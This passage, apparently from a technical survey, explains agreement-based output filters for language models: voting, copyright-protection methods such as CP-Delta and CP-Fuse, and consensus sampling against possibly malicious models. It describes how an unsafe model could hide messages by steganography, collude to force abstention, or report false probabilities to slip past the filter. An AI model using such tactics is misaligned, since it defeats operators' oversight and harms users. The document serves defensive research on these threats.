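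The filter often doesn't need to draw all n samples. A best-of-five vote is over once three samples agree, so stopping there gives the same result with less compute. At p = 10%, the vote takes 3.3 samples on average instead of five. However, the filter must then draw samples one after another or in small batches, so the user waits longer than if it drew them all at once.

Stopping early avoids more samples when the vote is larger. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) simulated a rule that stopped sampling once a consensus had formed. The rule used 19.8 samples on average instead of 50 and had the same error rate. Agreement was therefore a good sign that more sampling would not change the answer, even though the answer was often wrong.

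### Wrong answers with high agreement

Ding's main experiment tested whether high agreement means an answer is right. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question from three GPT-4.1 models, 265,000 in total. When at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1 model's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

The model reached 80% agreement on 77% of GPQA questions, and its majority answer was wrong on 52% of all questions. A filter with an 80% threshold would have withheld nearly a quarter of the answers and barely reduced the error rate. At the same level of agreement, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini had a lower error rate of 36%, which fell to 28% when it reasoned step by step.

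GPT-4.1 is an older model from 2025, and Ding did not test models trained to reason before answering. A smaller check on 48 questions with ten samples each included Claude Opus 4.7, whose majority answer was wrong 36% of the time when at least 80% of its samples agreed. Some GPQA answer keys may also be wrong, which would make the error rates look too high.

Part of this agreement came from the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority vote chose the same content in every order for only 56% of them. Requiring the same answer in every order should remove most of this effect, but some errors remain. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports that two recent models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash, passed such a test on 46% and 35% of questions respectively, and that about 18% of those answers were still wrong.

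In *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026), the small model Qwen3-8B answered each medical exam question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 59% of the questions in MedQA, a standard set, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder, expert-level set, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. When the model was then given documents with arguments against its answer, it changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers, depending on the test, and 3.3% to 5.5% of its correct ones. Challenging a unanimous answer therefore gives some information about whether it is correct, but most of the wrong answers stayed the same.

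### A stable preference for one wrong answer

Wrong answers could get many votes for two reasons. The model may assign a high probability to one wrong answer, so that independent samples keep producing it. Or samples drawn in the same run may not be independent, and so agree more often than that probability predicts.

Zhang and colleagues separated these explanations using Ding's data, in which several people had often put the same question to the same model. For each run of 50 samples in which a wrong answer won, they estimated the model's preferences from the other runs on that question. They simulated 50 independent votes with those preferences and kept the simulations in which a wrong answer won. To measure how much of the agreement the stable preference explains, they divided the wrong winner's average vote share in those simulations by its share in the real data.

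For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, wrong answers that won the vote had about 87% of the votes in the real data and about 79% in the simulations, so the preference explained roughly nine-tenths of the agreement. Across the GPT-4.1 family, it explained 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. A simulation that spread wrong votes evenly over the wrong options explained only 34% to 55% of the agreement.

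The unexplained agreement doesn't prove that samples influence one another, because the course participants wrote their own prompts and the model's preferences may have differed from run to run. A simulation that allowed for such differences produced even more agreement on AIME than there was in the real data. Zhang and colleagues also collected new samples from five open-weight models with a fixed procedure, and in those samples the stable preference explained essentially all the agreement on both sets of questions. Because the models and the procedure both changed, the comparison can't show which change removed the unexplained agreement.

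For a filter that resamples one model on one fixed prompt, this supports the use of the binomial formula.

### Voting on radiology questions

Wind and colleagues tested whether voting makes medical answers safer. Eight of their models answered the 200 radiology questions under three conditions: with no reference material, with a radiologist's explanation that supported the right answer but included one distracting sentence, and with passages retrieved from the reference site Radiopaedia. The researchers compared a single greedy answer with the most common answer among 20 samples at temperature 0.7. To save computation, they drew only five samples from DeepSeek-V3.2 and three from DeepSeek-R1.

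A high-risk error is again a wrong answer that could lead to serious clinical harm. The stricter label "unsafe" applied to options that directly supported an unsafe diagnosis, interpretation or recommendation. The arrows in the table run from the single answer to the vote.

| Measure | No reference material | Explanation with a distraction | Retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 79.3% → 80.0% | 94.5% → 94.6% | 80.8% → 81.2% |
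| High-risk errors | 9.4% → 9.1% | 2.8% → 2.8% | 7.4% → 6.9% |
| Unsafe answers | 1.1% → 1.1% | 0.3% → 0.2% | 1.1% → 1.1% |
| Dangerous overconfidence, vote only | 6.9% | 2.2% | 4.8% |

Voting barely reduced unsafe answers. The only change was 0.1 percentage points, or about two answers out of 1,600. High-risk errors fell by at most half a percentage point. The vote had little to correct because the models nearly always gave the same answer when sampled again.

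To measure dangerous overconfidence, the researchers first calculated a confidence score from the spread of the votes:

confidence = 1 − H / ln(m + 1).

H is the entropy of the votes, and m is the number of answer options plus one for invalid responses. The score is 1 if all the samples agree. An answer counts as dangerously overconfident if it is wrong, is labeled high-risk or unsafe, and has a confidence of at least 0.80.

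To meet that standard on a question with four options, at least 19 of 20 samples must agree, since a split of 18 to 2 scores 0.798 and just misses it. With five options, 18 are enough. Every dangerously overconfident answer would therefore have passed a filter that required 90% agreement. When the model answered without reference material, such answers made up 6.9% of the total, compared with 9.1% for all high-risk errors after the vote. Raising the threshold to 90% would therefore have removed at most about a quarter of those errors.

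The exact rates depend on the radiologist's judgement, and a second radiologist agreed with only 59.8% of the high-risk labels. The comparison between single answers and votes is more reliable, since both used the same labels.

Requiring several models to agree would not have removed these errors either. In a separate test of four three-model panels without reference material, all three models chose the same wrong option on an average of 5.9% of questions. Better information had a much larger effect than voting. Across the full set of 34 models, providing a correct explanation with nothing distracting cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. This is a best case, because the radiologist wrote the explanations knowing the right answers. Passages retrieved from Radiopaedia, which a real product could use, reduced high-risk errors only to 9.6%.

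## Comparing probabilities when texts never match

Voting works poorly on long answers, which rarely match in wording or even in meaning. Another approach takes a single candidate answer and computes the probability that each model would write exactly that text.

Even when two models assign a text tiny probabilities, the ratio between those probabilities shows whether both models support it. Suppose a model writes an essay to which it assigns a probability of 10^−60. If a second model assigns the same essay 10^−61, it is only ten times less likely to write it, so both models support the essay even though neither is likely to write it again. If the second model assigns it 10^−90, it is 10^30 times less likely to write it, so the essay is peculiar to the first model.

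### Near access-freeness

This approach comes from research on copyright. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) wanted to guarantee that a model would not reproduce protected works from its training data. To prove copying under US law, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. The paper therefore compares the model with a "safe" model that never had access to the work and could reproduce it only by coincidence.

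Their condition, near access-freeness, limits how much more likely an output may be under the real model than under the safe one. On a prompt x, a model p meets the condition with a budget of b bits if, for every protected work and every output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^b × safe(y | x),

where "safe" is a model trained without that work. Adding this up over all outputs that resemble the work shows that p's chance of copying it is at most 2^b times the safe model's chance. If the safe model would produce a passage with probability 2^−300, a budget of 10 bits allows at most 2^−290, which is still negligible.

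### CP-Delta: the smaller of two probabilities

Vyas and colleagues build such a model with a rule called CP-Delta. The developer splits the training data in two, so that each protected work appears in only one part, and trains a separate model on each part. For any given work, at least one of the models, q₁ or q₂, has never seen it. The combined model gives every output the smaller of its two probabilities, rescaled so that the total is 1:

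p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z, where Z = Σ_y min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)).

Z is the overlap between the two models. The smaller of their two probabilities never exceeds either one, so p(y | x) is at most q₁(y | x) / Z and at most q₂(y | x) / Z. The budget is therefore log₂(1/Z) bits, which is 1 bit if Z is 1/2 and about 10 bits if Z is 1/1000.

In an example from the paper, two models each reproduce a different memorised work half the time and otherwise behave identically. Each memorised work has a probability of 0.5 under one model and 0 under the other, so the minimum is 0 and the combined model never reproduces either work. The outputs that the models share have a total probability of 0.5 under both, which rescaling doubles to 1.

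Calculating Z for whole texts would require summing over every possible text, so the researchers applied the rule one token at a time in their language experiment. They trained two 350-million-parameter models on separate parts of C4, a large collection of web text. The combined model predicted text slightly better than either original, and the average budget per token was 7% of the average entropy per token. If those averages held throughout a passage, the limit on the chance of copying it would shrink as the passage got longer.

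### CP-k: rejecting suspicious outputs

A second method, CP-k, works on whole outputs and can use a model trained on all the data. The program draws an output y from that model and divides the probability the model assigns to y by the probability each safe model assigns to it. If the ratio exceeds 2^b for any safe model, the program discards y and draws again until an output passes. If a share ν of the draws pass, the final budget is b + log₂(1/ν) bits, because discarding some outputs makes the others more likely.

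To test this, Vyas and colleagues added many copies of two pictures to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and trained an image generator that reproduced both. A threshold of 500 bits rejected 3.5% of the generator's images, and none of 2,000 images from the filtered model were copies. This threshold lets the filtered model be up to 2^500 times as likely as a safe model to produce a given image. But the researchers estimate that a safe model would produce a given image by coincidence with a probability of about 2^−7680, so the filtered model's probability of copying it is still below 2^−7000. This calculation applies only to exact copies, and near copies are more likely to arise by chance.

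### Budgets that grow with the text

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) pairs a large model with a small one trained only on openly licensed text. At each token, it blends the two models' probabilities, staying as close to the large model as a per-token budget allows. The method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the large and small models, and one pairing took 1.1 times as long to run as the large model alone.

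Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, calculated what those budgets guarantee. At a setting He and colleagues used, the budget is about 4.3 bits per token, or 866 bits for a 200-token answer. Under the small model, a typical 50-token stretch of a protected book has a probability of about 2^−231. Once the budget reaches 231 bits, it no longer limits the probability of copying that stretch. Even a budget of 144 bits allows copying up to 63% of the time, because the budget limits the average log ratio, not the ratio for every output.

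In Vijayavallabh's tests, the method copied protected passages only at budgets too large to guarantee anything. But only one published budget was small enough to limit copying of a 50-token stretch, and at that budget, AI judges in the main comparison rated the method's answers no better than the small model's.

Vijayavallabh proposes drawing n complete answers from the safe model and choosing one by any rule. An output can be chosen only if it is among the draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance in a single draw, so no output can become more than n times as likely, however long it is. The same limit applies to ordinary voting. A vote over ten samples from one model can make a harmful output more likely, but at most ten times as likely.

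### What near access-freeness leaves out

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves with two constructions that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still copy its training data verbatim.

One construction uses a training method that stores every work under a short description of its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. If a prompt matches a description, the model returns the work. Suppose a developer combines two such models, q₁ and q₂, with CP-Delta, and a user enters the description of a story that only q₁ was trained on. q₁ gives the story a probability of 1 and everything else 0. q₂ gives every text a nonzero probability, say 2^−300 for this story. CP-Delta takes the smaller probability for each text, which is 2^−300 for the story and 0 for everything else. After rescaling, the combined model returns the story every time.

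This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the budget on this prompt is 300 bits. The budget depends on the prompt, which the user chooses. CP-Delta also has to return something, even if the two models have almost nothing in common. A filter that could abstain would nearly always do so here.

Cohen's other construction leaks training data through repeated queries. If the prompt is the number j, the model returns the jth bit of its training data slightly more often than the opposite bit. A budget of 0.1 bits lets it return the correct bit up to 53.6% of the time. One answer reveals almost nothing, but a majority vote over 2,000 answers is right more than 99.9% of the time. A user who sends enough queries can recover the entire dataset.

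These models are artificial, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many natural settings. Cohen also discusses some experimental evidence against near access-freeness, from an attack in which Li, Shen and Kawaguchi prompted a protected image generator repeatedly and kept the output closest to a target picture. Repetition raised their success rate from 0.40% to 13.64% with the picture's original caption, and from 8.52% to 77.36% with optimised prompts. Their version of CP-k fixed the share of outputs that passed, rather than fixing the threshold for passing, so Cohen considers the result strong but not conclusive evidence of a weakness in CP-k.

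### Consensus sampling step by step

Kalai and colleagues adapt these ideas to a group of models in which some may be malicious and nobody knows which. The operator chooses k models, assumes that at least s of them are safe, and sets a maximum number of rounds, R. For each prompt, the program does the following:

1. It picks one of the k models at random and draws a candidate answer y from it.
2. It computes the probability that each of the k models assigns to y.
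3. It divides the mean of the s smallest probabilities by the mean of all k, and returns y with a probability equal to the result.
4. If it doesn't return y, it starts again with a new draw. After R unsuccessful rounds, it abstains.

If all the models give y the same probability, the ratio in step 3 is 1 and the program always returns y. If one model gives y a much higher probability than the others do, only the denominator rises, so the program will probably reject y.

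Kalai and colleagues describe CP-Delta as analogous to the case s = 1, but their algorithm, consensus sampling, can abstain. In Cohen's example of the stored story, consensus sampling with two models and s = 1 would return the story with probability at most R × 2^−300.

### Why the risk is at most R times that of the safest models

The central theorem is that the delivered harm rate is at most R times the average harm rate of the s safest models. The proof starts by defining f(y) as the mean of all k probabilities for an output y, and g(y) as the mean of the s smallest.

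A round draws y with probability f(y) and accepts it with probability g(y) / f(y), so the round returns y with probability f(y) × g(y) / f(y) = g(y).

The mean of the s smallest probabilities is no higher than the mean of any other s probabilities on the list. So g(y) is at most the average probability that the s safest models give y. Adding this up over all harmful outputs shows that a round returns something harmful with probability at most ε, the average harm rate of those s models. The program runs at most R rounds, so it returns something harmful with probability at most R × ε.

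The proof works for any set of harmful outputs, even one that nobody can define or recognise. It also makes no assumptions about the other k − s models.

The limit is useful only if ε is very small. In a November 2025 talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Kalai guessed that jailbreaks might succeed against then-current models about 5% of the time. If ε were 5%, the limit on the probability of harm with R = 10 rounds would be 50%. The method is better suited to harms that a safe model would almost never produce by accident. If ε is 10^−12, the limit is one in ten billion even with 100 rounds.

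### Two safe answers and one harmful one

Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs. A and B are safe and H is harmful. Models 1 and 2 are safe, and an attacker controls model 3. The operator sets s = 2.

| | A | B | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Model 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Mean of all three (f) | 0.4 | 0.293 | 0.307 |
| Mean of the two smallest (g) | 0.3 | 0.195 | 0.01 |
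| Chance of acceptance (g/f) | 75% | 66% | 3.3% |

Without a filter, returning a randomly chosen model's answer would produce H 31% of the time. With consensus sampling, each round returns A with probability 30%, B with 19.5% and H with 1%. In the remaining 49.5% of rounds, the program rejects the candidate and tries again.

| Rounds (R) | A | B | H | Abstains | Guaranteed limit on H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
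| 1 | 30.0% | 19.5% | 1.0% | 49.5% | 1% |
| 2 | 44.9% | 29.2% | 1.5% | 24.5% | 2% |
| 5 | 57.6% | 37.5% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 5% |
| 10 | 59.4% | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 10% |

With five rounds, the filter delivers H about 1.9% of the time and abstains about 3% of the time. More rounds barely increase the harm, because the program has usually returned something before it reaches them. But 1.9% is almost twice the safe models' rate of 1%, so an operator who knew that model 1 was safe would do better to use it alone.

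A more cautious choice of s can make the program deliver H more often. With s = 1, the program uses only the smallest probability for each output, so model 3 can block B by giving it a probability of zero. After five rounds, the program delivers H 4.0% of the time, about twice as often as with s = 2, and abstains 56% of the time. Each round still returns H with a probability of 1%, but more rounds end in rejection, so the program runs more rounds on average. Kalai and colleagues write that a smaller s gives safer outputs, which is true of the guaranteed limit but not of every case.

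Comparing probabilities works better than matching texts when each answer has many wordings. Suppose A stands for a million different texts, and each model spreads its probability for A evenly among them. Two samples of A would almost never match verbatim. Consensus sampling would still return some version of A 57.6% of the time, because dividing all three probabilities by a million leaves their ratios unchanged. This works only if the models give more probability to the same wordings.

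### How often the filter abstains

A round returns some output with probability Z = Σ_y g(y), which is 0.505 in the example. The program abstains only if all R rounds fail, so its abstention rate is

(1 − Z)^R.

If most of the models are safe, an attacker can lower Z only to a certain point. Let a = k − s be the number of models that may be unsafe. For any a + 1 of the safe models, let Δ be their overlap, the sum over all outputs of the lowest probability that any of them assigns to that output.

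For any output, only a of the k probabilities rank above the s-th smallest. At least one model in the group of a + 1 must therefore have a probability no higher than the s-th smallest, so the group's lowest probability can't be higher either. Since g is the mean of s numbers that include the s-th smallest, it is at least the group's lowest probability divided by s. Adding up over all outputs gives Z ≥ Δ/s, and so

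abstention rate ≤ (1 − Δ/s)^R.

In the example, the safe models overlap by 0.9, so by the formula the chance of abstaining is at most 0.55^5, or about 5%. The actual chance is 3%. Without a safe majority, there is no such limit, because the unsafe models can force the program to abstain by giving zero probability to everything the safe models would write.

Low overlap also weakens the safety guarantee, because the operator has to run more rounds to compensate. If two safe models out of three overlap by only 0.2, it takes 29 rounds to guarantee an abstention rate below 5%, and the limit on the harm rate rises to 29 times the safe models' average.

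Overlap can fall quickly as texts get longer. Suppose two models repeatedly choose between two equally good punctuation styles, and one picks the first style 60% of the time while the other picks it 40% of the time. Their overlap is 80% after one choice but only 4% after 100 independent choices. Kalai and colleagues note that the decline may be slower in practice, since a good model tends to keep to the style the text already uses. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant of consensus sampling that returns a fallback answer instead of abstaining.

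### What "optimal" means here

Kalai and colleagues also prove that their algorithm is optimal in a specific worst-case sense. The worst-case factor of a rule for choosing outputs is the largest ratio, across all outputs and all groups of s models, between the rule's probability for an output and the group's average probability for it. This factor measures how much the rule could amplify harm if nobody knew which output was harmful or which models were safe.

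If the algorithm could run forever, it would return outputs in proportion to g, with a worst-case factor of 1/Z. Any other rule that always answers must give some output a higher probability than the algorithm would. For that output, the rule's probability is more than 1/Z times that of the group formed by the s models with the lowest probabilities. Abstaining part of the time reduces the factor in proportion, so no other rule can match the algorithm's abstention rate without a higher worst-case factor.

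Another rule can still do better on a particular prompt. In the example, returning outputs in proportion to the median of their three probabilities would return H only 1.1% of the time and never abstain. But if B were the harmful output and model 2 the unsafe model, the median rule would return B 43% of the time, compared with 39% for consensus sampling with unlimited rounds. The theorem also covers only a worst case in which any output might be harmful. A filter with outside information, such as a package registry, can rule out some outputs directly.

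### Hidden messages

The harm that best fits these assumptions is steganography, or hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content. A model could hide one bit by writing "big" for 0 and "large" for 1, and 64 such choices could carry 64 bits. If the model and the recipient share a secret key, the choices look random to everyone else. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that no efficient inspector, however capable, can reliably distinguish such a text from an innocent one.

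The models' probabilities can reveal a hidden message that isn't apparent from the text. An honest model that makes 64 choices, each between two equally likely options, gives any particular combination a probability of 2^−64. A model that is hiding a specific message gives the matching text a probability close to 1. With two honest models, one dishonest one and s = 2, the program accepts that text with a probability of about 3 × 2^−64, or one in six billion billion. The program does this without decoding the message or detecting that there is one.

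A subtler attacker could stay close to the honest models. Suppose the two honest models are identical, and the third copies them but avoids every text that stands for 0 in a secret code. If the program always answered, the recipient would read the intended bit, 1, two-thirds of the time, rather than the half expected by chance. This leaks some information, but no output becomes more than twice as likely.

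Kalai and colleagues prove a general limit on how much information the unsafe models can leak. Consensus sampling with R rounds has the same effect as drawing R answers from the safe models alone and letting the unsafe models influence only which answer the program returns, or whether it abstains. This choice among R + 1 options can convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits, which is 2.6 bits for five rounds and 6.7 bits for 100. A random 16-digit number contains about 53 bits, so a single answer can't reliably carry one.

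This comparison requires the models' true probabilities. If a model always produced the same text but reported a probability of 2^−64 for it, all three figures would agree and the text would pass. The operator's own software should therefore sample each token from the model's reported probabilities, so that they are the actual ones.

### Access and assumptions

The program needs the exact probability that each model assigns to text written by the other models, so it can't include a closed model whose provider returns only text. Each round requires one new answer and its probability under each of the k models. In the three-model example with R = 5, the program runs 1.9 rounds on average.

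Models also divide text into tokens differently, and the same sentence may correspond to several token sequences in one model. The method of He et al. handles this by converting each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte, a unit common to all models. Sampling settings matter too. If a model samples only from its 40 most likely tokens at each step, one token outside those 40 gives the whole text a probability of zero.

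Models that reason at length before answering are likely to be harder still to compare. The probability of a final answer is the sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, which no program can calculate exactly. Vyas and colleagues faced a similar problem with image generators, which can reach the same picture by many paths, so they compared the probabilities of whole paths. Reasoning models would probably overlap very little under this method, because both models would have to be likely to produce the same reasoning word for word.

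Even with full access, the guarantee depends on at least s models being safe on the prompt, which the algorithm can't check. The guarantee also applies to only one prompt at a time. If the safe models' harm rate is one in a billion and R is 10, the limit is one in 100 million for a single prompt but 1% over a million prompts.

Leaks accumulate in the same way. With R = 63, each answer can leak up to 6 bits, the same limit as choosing among 64 drafts. For such a choice, Vijayavallabh calculates that a typical 50-token passage is guaranteed protection for only 38 queries if whatever picks the drafts is colluding with the users. The cap would apply to all users who might pool their answers together, and few public services could accept such a cap.

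## Handling disagreement between the samples

Consensus sampling releases a long answer only if several models give it similar probabilities, and even harmless models seldom do. Suppose two models share 98% of their probability at each token, and each puts its remaining 2% on tokens the other never uses. Over a 200-token answer, they share 0.98^200 of their probability, or about 1.8%. If they share 95% at each token, they share only about 0.0035% over the same length.

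Those figures are a worst case. If both models use the same tokens at slightly different rates, the differences partly cancel out, because one token in a text may be likelier under the first model and the next likelier under the second. Suppose both models choose between the same two tokens, one with probabilities of 51% and 49% and the other with the reverse. They also share 98% per token, but after 200 independent choices they still share about 78%.

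Vyas and colleagues found low overlap even between two models trained in the same way on separate parts of the same web text. The average budgets were 0.228 bits per token for the 350-million-parameter models and 0.508 bits for a pair with 125 million parameters, which correspond to a typical overlap of about 85% and 70% per token. Over 200 tokens, the smaller budget adds up to about 46 bits, so the overlap could be as low as one in 70 trillion. Models from different companies may well overlap less.

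The loss may be smaller if, as Kalai and colleagues argue, a good model adapts to the style of the text so far. In the earlier example of two models with different punctuation habits, the overlap stays at 80% if the first punctuation choice determines the later ones. Adapting probably helps less with content, such as which side effects to mention and in what order.

An operator with access to the models' probabilities can estimate the overlap. The operator draws answers from one model, divides the second model's probability for each answer by the first's, caps each ratio at 1, and averages the ratios. If the average is close to zero on real prompts, the filter will abstain on almost all of them.

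### More rounds or a looser test

Abstaining is the default response to disagreement. An operator who finds it too frequent can run more rounds. Reducing the abstention rate to 5% takes about 3/Z rounds, where Z is the chance that a round returns an answer. That is about 170 rounds if Z is 1.8%, and about 85,000 if Z is 0.0035%. The limit on harm rises in proportion to the number of rounds, while the limit on leaked information is 7 bits for 170 rounds and 16 bits for 85,000. If a safe model produces a given harm once in a trillion answers, even 85,000 rounds keep the limit on that harm below one in ten million. But writing 85,000 answers to deliver one would be too expensive for most products.

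Kalai and colleagues also describe a version with slack, which multiplies each candidate's chance of acceptance by 2^L, capped at 1. The limit on harm rises by the same factor, and the limit on leakage rises by L bits. This weakens the guarantee as much as running 2^L times as many rounds would, but takes far less computation.

When overlap is moderate, extra rounds can work better than slack. In the earlier example with two safe answers and one harmful one, a single round with two bits of slack abstains 27% of the time and delivers the harmful answer 4.0% of the time. Two rounds without slack abstain 24.5% of the time and deliver the harmful answer 1.5% of the time.

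Slack is more useful when the filter would otherwise need an impractical number of rounds, but the filter may then need a lot of slack. Closing a gap of 46 bits would raise the leakage limit to at least 46 bits, close to the 53 bits in a random 16-digit number. Kalai and colleagues argue that the limit is pessimistic, since an attacker who doesn't know the other models' probabilities would struggle to use all the slack. That seems reasonable for private models, but if the other models have public weights, the attacker can compute the same probabilities as the operator.

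### Asking for less text

Restricting the form of the output can avoid the problem. With a yes-or-no question, two models that answer "yes" 95% and 90% of the time overlap by 95%, and the answer can carry at most one bit of hidden information. Kalai and colleagues expect substantial overlap on other tightly specified outputs too, such as chemical formulas. A medical product could ask the models only for a dose and insert it into a sentence written by a pharmacist, but the user would lose any explanation from the models.

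Short answers don't guarantee agreement on hard questions. In Liu's tests, the four-model jury was unanimous on 93.5% of grade-school maths problems but only 53.4% of OlympiadBench problems. Abstaining when the jury disagreed raised accuracy on the OlympiadBench problems it answered from 73.4% to 92.5%, which made abstaining worthwhile where accuracy mattered most.

### Steering models towards a common answer

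For longer text, Kalai and colleagues suggest using a small model that is unlikely to hide anything harmful. Several large models each write a short hint, and the small model writes a full answer from each hint. If the hints are similar, the resulting distributions over answers should overlap much more than those of the large models. The large models could also check whether the small model's answer is valid.

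The quality of the answer is then limited by what the small model can write with a hint. The small model might need an impractical number of attempts to write a valid version of a difficult proof. A malicious large model could also use its hint to pass on a message, although a short hint leaves little room for one. Kalai and colleagues present these designs as ideas for future work and do not test them.

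Anchored Decoding (He et al.) is a working method with a similar structure. It blends a large model with a small one trained on openly licensed text, and a budget limits how far the output can diverge from the small model. Any budget left unused on tokens where the two models agree carries over to tokens where they differ. If the prompt itself looks memorised, the budget starts in deficit, so the first tokens come almost entirely from the small model. The method always returns an answer, but most of its published budgets are too large to guarantee much over a long text.

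### Combining models one token at a time

Another way to avoid abstaining is to settle disagreements token by token. At each step, the program combines the models' probabilities, picks a token, and gives all the models the same text to continue. It could take the smaller of two probabilities for each token and rescale, as CP-Delta does for whole texts, but rescaling at every token can hide a large disagreement.

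Suppose model 1 has memorised a passage and gives each correct next token a probability of 0.999, while model 2 has never seen the passage and gives each of those tokens 0.2. The combined model takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each token, then rescales. The smaller probability is 0.2 for the correct token and at most 0.001 for all other tokens combined, so the correct token has a probability of at least 0.995 after rescaling. The combined model therefore reproduces a 200-token passage at least 37% of the time. Model 2 alone would do so with a probability of about 10^−140, and a filter that compared whole texts would almost certainly reject the passage.

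Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) address this in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* with a method called CP-Fuse. It raises each of two models' next-token probabilities to an adjustable power, which acts as that model's weight, and multiplies the results. If the text so far is much more likely under model 1, CP-Fuse shifts weight to model 2 until the text is about equally likely under both, and if necessary it takes the next token from model 2 alone. A passage that only one model has memorised soon upsets this balance, so CP-Fuse becomes less likely to continue it.

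To test CP-Fuse, Abad and colleagues split each dataset in two and trained a separate model on each half for 50 rounds, so that both models memorised their examples. They then prompted the models with the openings of training examples. The table gives the average length, in characters, of the longest exact copies in the worst 5% of outputs on one half of the data.

| Task | Model trained on the text | Model not trained on it | CP-Delta at each token | CP-Fuse |
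|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 1,470 | 43 | 273 | 70 |
| Maths abstracts | 1,398 | 42 | 342 | 56 |
| Stories | 1,316 | 26 | 37 | 28 |

CP-Fuse made the copied passages 21 to 48 times shorter, close to the length a model produces by chance. The version of CP-Delta in this test used the square root of the product of the two probabilities rather than the smaller of the two, and still copied long passages of code and abstracts. CP-Fuse did not reduce quality, solving 47% of the problems in a set of programming tasks, compared with 43% and 42% for the two original models.

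These results depend on each protected text appearing in only one model's training data. If both models have memorised the same passage or learned the same harmful behaviour, both give that text similarly high probability, and the method does not steer away from it. Unlike consensus sampling, CP-Fuse also has no fixed limit on harm.

### Whole answers compared with single tokens

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) compare the two approaches directly in *Defense via Consensus*. They trained two copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to end every answer with a joke. They also trained one copy to begin its answers with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". The joke represented a useful skill that both sources teach, and each opening word represented an unwanted habit that only one source teaches.

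Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 test requests, even with up to 64 rounds each. Nearly every answer began with a word that the other model almost never used, so no complete answer had support from both. Taking the smaller of the two models' probabilities at each token worked much better, because the program could drop the disputed opening and continue with the rest of the answer. Of 320 answers, 305 ended with the joke and none began with either model's opening word.

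Narang and colleagues then trained a new model on answers produced by the token-by-token rule. The new model kept the joke in 301 of 320 answers, again with neither opening word. Training it takes extra work at the start, but the finished product has to run only one model.

Consensus sampling sometimes failed without abstaining. When the unwanted habit was a hidden preference for pandas or eagles, it rarely abstained but kept more of the preference than another token-by-token rule did. That rule starts from the model as it was before the new training and accepts a change in a token's probability only if all the trained models changed it in the same direction. Otherwise it uses the original probability, so the original model must be safe enough to fall back on.

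Requiring every model to agree can also remove useful behaviour that one of them never learned. When only three of four models had learned to add the joke, the unanimous rule produced no jokes in 128 answers. Requiring agreement from any three models restored the joke in 104. But the same three-model rule allowed harmful answers when Narang and colleagues trained some of the models on bad medical advice. Of 80 medical answers, 1 was bad when one of the four models had this training, 13 when two had it, and 36 when three had it. The rule that falls back on the original model kept the rate of bad answers between 2.5% and 5.0%, even with three badly trained models.

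### Reliable Consensus Sampling

A filter can also be designed never to abstain. Cui and colleagues, in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, propose a method of this kind called Reliable Consensus Sampling. It starts with R rounds of ordinary consensus sampling, but saves every rejected candidate in a buffer along with its chance of acceptance. If all R rounds fail, the program selects an answer from the buffer in two steps:

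1. It makes a shortlist of the s candidates with the highest chance of acceptance, or of all the candidates if there are no more than s.
2. For each one, it adds up the n − s largest probabilities that any of the n models gave it, and returns the candidate with the highest total.

Cui and colleagues designed the final step to resist collusion. In ordinary consensus sampling, unsafe models can collude by giving almost no probability to safe answers, which makes the program reject those answers. The final step ignores the lowest probabilities, so this tactic can no longer eliminate a safe answer.

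But the final step creates the opposite weakness, because an unsafe model can give its own answer a high probability. In the example with two safe answers and one harmful one, the unsafe model gives the harmful answer 0.9, while no model gives a safe answer more than 0.6. With two rounds and s = 2, both rejected candidates reach the shortlist, and the final step picks the harmful one whenever it is shortlisted. Reliable Consensus Sampling returns the harmful answer 22% of the time, compared with 1.5% for ordinary consensus sampling and 31% for a model chosen at random.

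Long texts make this weakness worse. An honest model may give an essay a probability of 10^−60, while a malicious model can give its own prepared text a probability close to 1. The shortlist offers some protection if R is much larger than s, since the prepared text is then very unlikely to be accepted, but it offers none if R is no larger than s.

Cui and colleagues tested the method on simulated groups of models, repeating each experiment 8,000 times. They based the safe models on three Qwen models' output probabilities for harmful requests and made the unsafe models by altering those probabilities. The "safe rate" is the share of final responses that came from a safe model. Cui and colleagues attribute the original method's low safe rate partly to abstention, which implies that abstentions count in the total. If so, the share left after subtracting safe answers and abstentions came from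 unsafe models.

| Setting | Original: safe model | Original: abstains | Original: unsafe model | New: safe model | New: unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half the models unsafe | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half the models unsafe | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe models collude | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

The new method answers many more queries. It raised the safe rate from 20.4% to 82.9%, but it also raised the share of queries answered by an unsafe model from about 8% to 17%. Under collusion, that share rose from about 16% to 32%.

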